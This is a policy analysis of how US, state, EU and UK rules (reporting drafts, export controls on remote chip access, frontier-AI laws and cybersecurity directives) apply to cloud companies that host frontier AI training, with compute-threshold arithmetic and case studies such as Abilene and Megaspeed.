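CoreWeave and the government both already know who OpenAI is, but the government may not know what OpenAI is training, when, or on how many chips. The January draft includes a form for reporting that information, which hosts would only have to fill in for foreign customers.

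### The September 2024 draft on large clusters

The second draft rule would have required reports directly from American companies. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding these reports to its existing surveys of American industry. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, "covered U.S. persons" would report every quarter and answer follow-up questions. These include companies that develop advanced models and those that acquire or possess large clusters.

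According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), developers would have to report models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Owners would have to report clusters that can perform at least 10^20 operations per second and have networks running at 300 gigabits per second or faster. Both would also report their plans for the next six months.

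How many chips that means depends on the number format. An H100 performs only half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, as on 8-bit ones:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s, counting 8-bit operations

10^20 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 H100s, counting 16-bit operations

A GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the threshold would be about 20,000 or 40,000 GB200s. At Abilene's IT power per chip, clusters of those sizes would need only about 41 or 82 MW.

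The two thresholds are reasonably consistent with each other. A cluster that just reaches 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at its full rated speed. In practice, clusters train models at well below that speed, and at 40% of it the job would take about a month.

A developer willing to take longer could do the same job on a much smaller cluster. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3 405B would need about six months, assuming 16-bit operations at 40% of peak speed. The developer would have to report the model, but the company hosting the cluster would not have to report it.

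Neocloud sites used to be too small to reach the cluster threshold, but the largest have now passed it. The table uses the site estimates from earlier sections, on the assumption that all the chips at a site share one fast network.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Above 50,500? | Above 101,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average CoreWeave data centre, end of 2024 | about 8,000 | No | No |
| CoreWeave in Denton, end of 2025 | 40,000 | No | No |
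| One IREN building for Microsoft at Childress, as planned | 57,000 | Yes | No |
| One Oracle building at Abilene | 127,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nebius in Vineland, possible by the end of 2026 | 175,000 | Yes | Yes |
| CoreWeave in Denton, as planned for mid-2026 | 250,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack is involved, October 2026 | 293,000 | Yes | Yes |

The number format therefore determines whether a site like one of IREN's buildings reaches the threshold, but it doesn't change the result for the largest sites. The assumption about networks may matter more, because an operator could divide 250,000 H100-equivalents into several clusters for different customers, each below the threshold.

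The September draft would have covered much of what the January draft leaves out. At Abilene, Oracle would have reported the cluster, and OpenAI would have reported the training of GPT-6 Astra if the run exceeded 10^26 operations, which it almost certainly did. Neither report would have depended on the customer's nationality. But the draft did not require hosts to verify who used a cluster, and a foreign developer renting in the US would not have been a covered US person. The government would have needed the January draft's training reports for that case.

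Biden's 2023 order was also a main basis for the September draft, along with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. When Trump revoked the order, he removed the instruction to write the rule but left the Act unchanged, so a later president could order something similar.

### Proposals that start from the amount of computing

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose know-your-customer rules designed for AI training from the start. The US government would require compute providers to check their customers and report high-risk ones. The rules would apply above a compute threshold, set high enough to capture frontier development while sparing other developers. They would not distinguish between hyperscalers and neoclouds. CoreWeave would be covered if it hosted work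 above the threshold, while a much larger cloud would have little to report if all its customers stayed below it.

They also want the threshold to be "dynamic". A fixed threshold, like the one in the September draft, catches a growing number of ordinary sites over time. A cluster of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s was exceptional in late 2024, but two years later a single building at Abilene exceeds that. Raising the threshold too quickly would miss sites that should be covered, because developers also learn to get better models from the same amount of computing.

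Heim and others returned to the subject in 2024 in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which gives compute providers a wider role that includes securing their systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against violations. They argue that a provider can usually tell large-scale training from inference, and estimate how much computing the training used, without looking at the customer's data. If they are right, a neocloud could file a useful training report even when its customer keeps the research secret.

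*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes furthest, proposing that large-scale providers log all use under verified identities and refuse computing above a set level to unverified customers. The proposal is meant to let governments pause frontier training, so American developers would need verification as much as foreign ones.

### The cost to small providers

In 2021, most of the companies that commented on an early version of the January draft expected it to be expensive. The Bureau of Industry and Security later estimated the total cost at about $270,000 to $172 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the Bureau did not know how many resellers sell IaaS.

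For one provider with foreign resellers, the Bureau's figures add up to about $27,000 to set up the programme and then $15,000 to $93,000 a year. At its expected 2026 revenue, CoreWeave would take in the higher yearly amount in less than four minutes. A neocloud renting out 100 H100s at $2 an hour each, 80% of the time, would take in about $1.4 million a year and spend 1% to 7% of it on compliance.

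These estimates are probably low because they include the hours of managers and lawyers but not those of the engineers who would have to build tools for detecting training runs. They are also based on at most 1,000 new accounts a year that need checking, at $39 each. A cloud that sells to individual programmers could have far more, whereas CoreWeave gets most of its revenue from a handful of companies. Relative to their size, the rule would therefore cost the least for providers that host frontier training and the most for small providers with many foreign customers.

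The January draft offers them some relief. A company that only resells another provider's computing could adopt that provider's programme, and any provider could apply for an exemption by showing that it has good defences against abuse. The exemption would not cover training reports.

A threshold based on capacity would exempt small providers. The 15 largest Western neoclouds after CoreWeave averaged at most about 57,000 H100-equivalents across all their sites at the end of 2025. With a threshold of 50,500 H100-equivalents for a single cluster, most of them probably would not have had to report anything, and the hundreds of smaller companies certainly would not have.

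Exempting small providers makes sense in a rule about frontier training, which nobody can do on 100 GPUs, but not in a rule about hacking, because an attacker may need only one rented server. Commerce put both aims into one draft and refused to exempt small companies because of the hacking aim. The reporting requirement for AI training already had a threshold of sorts, since it applied only to large models. A separate rule for AI training could exempt small providers and still achieve almost all of its purpose.

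It would still have to specify whose computing counts towards the threshold. Anthropic, for example, has about ten suppliers. If each host counted only its own machines, a developer could rent 40,000 H100-equivalents from each of four neoclouds and stay below the threshold of 50,500 at each one. That would be a poor way to pretrain a model, but it could work for reinforcement learning. To catch this, the government would have to add up a customer's use across all its hosts, which would require reports even from hosts below the threshold.

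## Export controls, remote access and smaller cloud companies

The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for the next four years Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. Export controls apply when a product crosses a border or passes to a new user. A customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Malaysia gets the computing power while the chip stays there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, concluded in 2009 that cloud computing was outside its regulations and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

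The export controls depended on who owned the chips. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for a data centre outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this still applied. A Chinese developer therefore couldn't freely put its own H100s in Malaysia, but it could rent H100s owned by a Malaysian company. Parekh, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, writes that large data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. He argues that the US government had mostly chosen this system.

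A Commerce Department rule has restricted such rentals since 19 November 2026. The broadest earlier attempt to control chips abroad was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the largest clouds

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with limits that depended on which of three groups the country was in. Buyers in the US and 18 close allies would have faced few limits, while buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo would have got almost no chips. Every other country would have had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027.

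A company could avoid the quotas by becoming a "verified end user", which required high standards of physical security, cybersecurity and supply-chain control. There were two versions:

- Universal status was open only to companies headquartered in the US or the 18 allies. One approval would have covered most of the world.
- National status was open to companies from any country not under an embargo. It needed a separate approval for each country and allowed up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2027.

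A company with universal status could have placed at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the US and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies would have had to keep at least half of their computing power in the US. The Bureau of Industry and Security would also have required 60 days' notice before a company moved chips between countries under the authorisation.

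The limits counted chips that the company owned, so the ownership estimates for the end of 2025 give a rough idea of their effect.

| Company | H100-equivalents owned | 25% limit outside the allied group | 7% limit in one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 1.25 million | 350,000 |
| Oracle | 0.9 million | 225,000 | 63,000 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 213,000 | 60,000 |
| Average of the next 15 Western neoclouds | at most 57,000 | 14,000 | 4,000 |

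Google could have installed up to 350,000 H100-equivalents in one country, equal to about a third of the finished Abilene campus, while the average smaller neocloud could have installed only 4,000. Universal status would have been of little use to a company of that size, because the rule let any buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. To get the status, the company would also have had to meet the same security standards as Google.

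National status would have suited small companies better, since 320,000 H100-equivalents is more than most of them own in total. The cost of meeting the security standards and applying country by country would have been their obstacle. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could realistically have qualified for universal status. Oracle and CoreWeave might have too, but with much less room to expand in any one country.

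Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice-president, wrote in January 2025 that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the US technology industry and would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Oracle had announced a $6.5 billion cloud investment in Malaysia three months earlier. Microsoft, a hyperscaler with far more room under the limits, also asked the Trump administration to loosen them.

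The Biden administration defended the rules by arguing that trusted companies could expand abroad quickly while most of the computing stayed in the US and allied countries. Percentage limits serve that aim because a company can add chips abroad only if it also adds them at home. A few large companies are also easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones. But a small company gets a much smaller allowance than a large one, even if both have equally excellent security.

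The rule would not have affected the main cases of frontier training outside the largest clouds, such as Abilene, because it did not limit the chips that Oracle or CoreWeave installed in the US.

### Licences after the rule's withdrawal

In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. No general replacement followed for a year and a half. Older licence requirements stayed in force, including those for the Gulf states, and the government approved individual exports.

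Commerce doesn't publish export licences, so the known ones are those that companies or governments have announced. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licences to ship more Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. The same month, Commerce authorised G42 of the Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Licences have therefore gone to companies other than hyperscalers, though G42 and Humain are both state-backed, unlike an ordinary neocloud.

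The November 2026 rule favours companies by nationality instead of size. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, now requires a licence. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements. CoreWeave, which has contracted power in Indonesia, gets the same exemption as Microsoft, while Nebius, based in Amsterdam, would need a licence for the same site.

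The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

### How the remote-access rule works

Sellers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which for an H100 is its trillions of 8-bit operations per second multiplied by eight:

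1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 300 GB200s, or roughly 1.1 MW of H100s. The September 2024 draft would have required a developer to report a model at 10^26 operations. A cluster of this size would need more than ten years to perform that many, assuming 16-bit operations at 40% of peak speed, so the threshold is far below the cluster size a frontier training run needs.

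The rule adds together "linked" data centres that share resources and work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid it simply by spreading a customer over several buildings. It also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence. Those already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027. The Bureau will consider applications case by case.

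| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| Selling them to a Malaysian neocloud with no Chinese customers | No licence | Licence |
| Selling them to CoreWeave for a site in Indonesia | No licence | No licence, if the seller reports |
| Renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese AI developer | Generally no licence | Licence |
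| Renting 1,000 H100s in the US to the same developer | Generally no licence | Apparently still no licence |

"Generally" is necessary because Morrison Foerster writes that the Bureau makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind.

This rule covers many companies that the January 2024 customer-identification draft would not. The draft applies to US persons who sell IaaS, whereas export controls apply to American chips wherever they are, so a Malaysian company using those chips is covered even if it has no US office. A data centre's operator can also be responsible even if another company sells the computing.

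The last row of the table shows the main remaining gap. A chip that stays in the US has not been exported, nor has it undergone an "in-country transfer", which export law defines as a change of use or user within a foreign country. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access itself, presumably including access to chips on US soil. The House had passed it by mid-November, but it was not yet law, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This would help most with providers that already want to cooperate.

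### Oracle's Chinese customers

Oracle's best-known Chinese AI customer is ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the US.

Oracle's obligations now depend on where the chips are and what ByteDance does with them. In Malaysia, Oracle is exempt from the country licence requirement but not from the one for serving Chinese companies. In the US, the new rule doesn't seem to apply, and the January 2024 draft rule, which would require Oracle to verify a foreign customer, is not in force.

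The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for social media users. This exemption could cover a good deal of ByteDance's computing, but the company also develops language models. A provider renting chips abroad to the company for both purposes would need to know which chips were used for each. Telling the two uses apart may be harder than recognising large-scale training in general, which Heim and his colleagues think a provider can usually do.

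### Smaller Asian clouds and the Megaspeed case

Renting chips to a Chinese company abroad is different from secretly moving them to China, which was already illegal without a licence. According to Epoch AI, most diverted chips seem to pass through server assemblers, which build complete machines around the chips, or through smaller Asian cloud companies. Its estimate of the number of smuggled chips ranges from well below China's official purchases to well above them.

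The most prominent allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities are investigating whether it broke export controls, and ABC News reports that it is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives a timeline. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed.

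Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, it said that inspections by the Bureau, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence" of illegal transfers (quoted in China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia has also called the diversion claims "debunked". In November 2026, Megaspeed said it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and inventory its chips (Cheong, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*, 2026).

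It is hard to accept that the inspections settled the matter while the criminal investigation continues, but the investigation doesn't prove the allegations. An independent inventory could show whether the chips are where they should be, but not who had used them remotely.

Later that month Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, so sellers need a licence to supply them with any item under US export controls and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, and notes that the Bureau did not say diversion had occurred. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped its own sales.

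Some chip sellers are reportedly stricter than the law requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that some now refuse to supply a neocloud that will rent any capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia's earlier limit on such rentals was half of a customer's GPUs. Sellers have good reason to prefer a total ban, because it is easier to check than a threshold of 758 H100s or an exemption for recommender systems. But a small neocloud could lose its chip supply for serving a customer that the rule allows.

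The change is already affecting the market. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale and that their rental prices fell about 7% in a month. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk in Malaysia, which attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026.

### Two risks that need different thresholds

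A government may worry that a large neocloud is hosting a frontier training run without the government's knowledge, or that a restricted user is getting computing power through a small company. A single rule would handle both problems badly.

For a frontier run, the government needs to know what the developer is training and on how many chips, whatever the developer's nationality. Few sites are large enough for such a run, so the reporting threshold can be high. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on GB200s, it used about 330 times the remote-access rule's computing-power threshold. Applying that lower threshold to every customer would produce many reports about ordinary work, since a neocloud with 57,000 H100-equivalents could have 75 tenants large enough to meet it.

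For restricted users, the government needs to know who owns the customer, who else can use the machines, and whether the chips are still in the data center. A high reporting threshold would defeat the purpose, because a restricted company could rent three times as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3 405B without triggering a report at the September 2024 draft's level of 50,500 H100s. Reporting duties also have to cover sellers and server assemblers, since a diverted chip may never reach a cloud company.

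Company size is only a rough guide to which risk matters. Oracle, for example, hosts frontier training for OpenAI and also has Chinese customers, so it would need to comply with both kinds of rule.

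## State and European laws: duties on developers and on data centres

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws impose duties on the company that develops a model, wherever it trains the model, but not on the company that hosts the training. European and British cybersecurity laws apply to cloud companies and data centres, but they cover break-ins and outages, not what customers compute.

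### Four laws on developers

| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue | Applies from | Duty on a host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | January 2026 | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | January 2027 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None |
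| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | Over 10^25 | No threshold | August 2025 | None |

**California.** SB 53 was the first US law on the safety of frontier AI, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks they find in models they use internally.

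The 10^26 operations include any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that pretrains a model at one host and completes its training at three others therefore has to add up the operations from all four, which no single host could do.

SB 53 covers a host only if it trains a frontier model itself, as Google and SpaceX do. Developers must publish facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to say where or when they trained it, or on how many chips. OpenAI could therefore comply in full without mentioning the Abilene data centre.

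New York Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the RAISE Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also requires large developers to register with the state.

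The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Training a model at Lake Mariner, the site where Fluidstack is involved, would bring it under the law. The training location matters mainly for models that a developer does not release, since a released model would almost certainly have users in New York.

One clause penalises "any person" who operates a large frontier model in New York without a current registration. Although that wording could be read to cover a neocloud running a customer's model, it probably doesn't, because only large developers have to register. The penalty is also small, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

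**Illinois.** SB 315 adds annual independent audits to much the same duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer must give its auditor all the material the audit reasonably needs, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. An auditor could presumably ask for the developer's cloud bills, which would show how many chips it rented and for how long, but the host doesn't have to answer the auditor's questions.

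The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US states. Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25, so a model trained with that much compute exceeds the European threshold but not the American one. Lighter duties under the Act start at about 10^23 operations.

The AI Act comes closer than the state laws to requiring a report on training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. It must also record how much computation it used and how long training took, and provide those records on request. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

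The AI Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect the models' physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A developer that rents its chips can do this only through its contract with the host, so the host may have security obligations to its customer, though none to the Commission.

### The California bill that would have covered hosts

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. The bill contained what a California State Assembly analysis called "know your customer" requirements for the operators of large computing clusters.

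The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) defines a cluster as machines that:

- are connected by a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits per second,
- have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, and
- can be used to train AI.

The federal draft of September 2024 used the same figure for computing capacity. About 50,500 H100s or 20,000 GB200s would reach it in 8-bit operations. A GB200 performs 4-bit operations twice as fast as 8-bit ones, so 10,000 would be enough to reach the figure if 4-bit operations count.

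Oracle would have met the definition by September 2025, when the first building at Abilene opened with 127,000 H100-equivalents. CoreWeave would probably have met it by mid-2026 if its site in Denton, Texas, grew as planned, or earlier if 4-bit operations count. The operator's duties didn't depend on the cluster being in California, though the state might have struggled to enforce them in Texas.

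An operator would have had duties whenever a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market prices. On H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed:

10^26 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15 × 40% × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 70 million H100-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. The same run on Blackwells at $3 an hour would cost about $83 million, so the cost test would have become the harder one to meet as computing got cheaper. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GB200s, the run would have met both tests after about two weeks.

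The operator would have had to record who the customer was, how the customer paid and what the computing was for, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to keep these records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Unlike the federal draft of January 2024, the bill did not distinguish between American and foreign customers, so Oracle, for example, would have had to ask OpenAI what it was training.

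Because the bill applied to whoever "operates" a cluster rather than whoever sells computing, it would probably have covered Fluidstack where it runs chips that Anthropic leases. A rule for IaaS sellers might miss that arrangement. The bill would have worked less well for resale. At Vineland, Nebius would have recorded Microsoft as its customer even if the machines were running OpenAI's work.

Enforcement would have been weak because the maximum fine was $50,000 for a first violation, about two minutes of CoreWeave's revenue, and $10 million for a series of related violations.

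SB 53 dropped the duties on hosts. Its sponsors also narrowed the duties on developers to reduce opposition, according to another California State Assembly analysis. They removed the requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

### Cybersecurity rules for clouds and data centres

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, generally applies to cloud providers and data-centre operators with at least 50 staff, or with both turnover and a balance sheet above €10 million. A neocloud that rents out only 100 H100s would be exempt if it had fewer than 50 staff.

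Companies under NIS2 must manage their security risks and report significant incidents. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For a cloud provider, a complete outage of more than 30 minutes counts as a significant incident.

Nebius is far above the size threshold, with revenue of $981 million in the third quarter of 2026. A cloud company falls under the jurisdiction of the country where it has its main EU establishment, so the Netherlands presumably has jurisdiction over Nebius, including its data centre in Finland. The directive takes effect through national laws, and the Netherlands missed the October 2024 deadline for adopting one. It is less clear whether Nebius would have to report an outage at the Vineland data centre in New Jersey, which serves an American customer.

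NIS2 defines a cloud service as access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". A cluster reserved for one tenant for five years is hardly elastic or shared, so a neocloud's largest contracts may not fit this definition well. The neocloud may still count as a data-centre operator, a category that would also include a company in Crusoe's position at Abilene. The American customer-identification draft leaves such a company out.

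If hackers stole a developer's unreleased model from Nebius's machines in Finland, Nebius would have to report the theft. But it would not have to report that the developer had trained the model there without telling any government, even if it knew.

**The proposed EU cloud law.** In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a law to expand Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign clouds. In the proposal, the Commission describes NIS2 as "fully focused on technical cybersecurity". The new law would require the Commission to monitor how much computing capacity the EU has and needs. This monitoring would produce totals for the EU but would not record who uses each site.

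The proposal also sets out four levels of independence from foreign control for clouds that serve public bodies. A company would not need recognition at any level to operate in the EU, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). In August, Parliament and the member states still had to negotiate the text. Nebius might benefit, because the third level generally excludes companies under non-EU control. Nscale, as a British company, could reach that level only if the Commission put the UK on a list of approved countries. The proposal would not require either company to find out what its customers train.

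British rules from 2018 already cover cloud providers, except small ones. The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add data centres as an essential service. As introduced, it would apply to sites with at least 1 MW of IT power, or 10 MW if a company runs the site only for itself. One megawatt can power about 690 H100s, so the bill would cover any neocloud site large enough to matter for frontier training.

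The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents as NIS2, and would also require data centres to warn customers whom an incident may affect, according to Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The bill was close to becoming law in late November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

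Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a government amendment from October would help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen, and would leave the details to later regulations. Those regulations might require more information from hosts, but the amendment concerns attacks, not training.

Nscale's revenue of $141 million in the first half of 2026 is well above the limit for the small-company exemption, so its cloud business is probably covered already. The new data-centre duties would affect little of its planned capacity for now. Its Loughton site would need about 50 MW but won't have a grid connection until the 2030s. Nscale's larger projects are in Texas, Norway and West Virginia, outside the UK and the EU. Its site at Sines, in Portugal, would come under NIS2.

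### Does it matter who the host is?

There is a good case for regulating only developers. A developer knows what it is training and why, and can add up the computing it uses across all its suppliers. Its duties stay the same when it changes hosts, as Anthropic did on a large scale in 2026. If every frontier developer reports honestly, a government gains little by also asking cloud providers such as CoreWeave.

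The weakness is that the developer decides for itself whether it has passed the threshold. The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the average share of peak speed achieved. A host has separate evidence of the first three in its own records.

Suppose a developer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days and says it stayed below 10^26 operations. If the chips ran at 40% of their 16-bit speed, the total was 1.2 × 10^26. The host might know only that the rate was between 30% and 50%, which puts the total between 0.9 and 1.5 × 10^26. The host couldn't settle a case this close from its records, which might also combine several separate jobs. But the records would make it easy to detect a developer that reported a tenth of the compute it used, or that didn't report at all.

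A host's reports are a useful check on a developer only if the host is independent of it. About half of the five leading developers' computing at the end of 2025 was on chips their own companies owned. A report from Google about Google DeepMind, for example, would add little. Amazon and Google, which host much of Anthropic's work, also invest in it. Neoclouds can depend heavily on one customer. CoreWeave got 45% of its revenue from a single customer in early 2026, so it would have a strong reason not to scrutinise that customer too closely.

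Developer duties therefore seem the right starting point, with host records as a backup. Requiring hosts to keep records and hand them over on request, as in SB 1047, would suit this better than requiring them to report constantly. An attorney general who already suspects a developer can probably subpoena its host today, but none of the four AI laws requires the host to keep the relevant records.

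The authorities would also need to know which hosts to ask. Anthropic's relationship with CoreWeave, for example, appears in neither company's securities filings. New York could fix this without a new law, because the amended RAISE Act lets the regulator consider additional reporting requirements, which could include the names of a developer's hosts. California could also address it through SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the aim of letting someone other than the developer verify who is covered. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.
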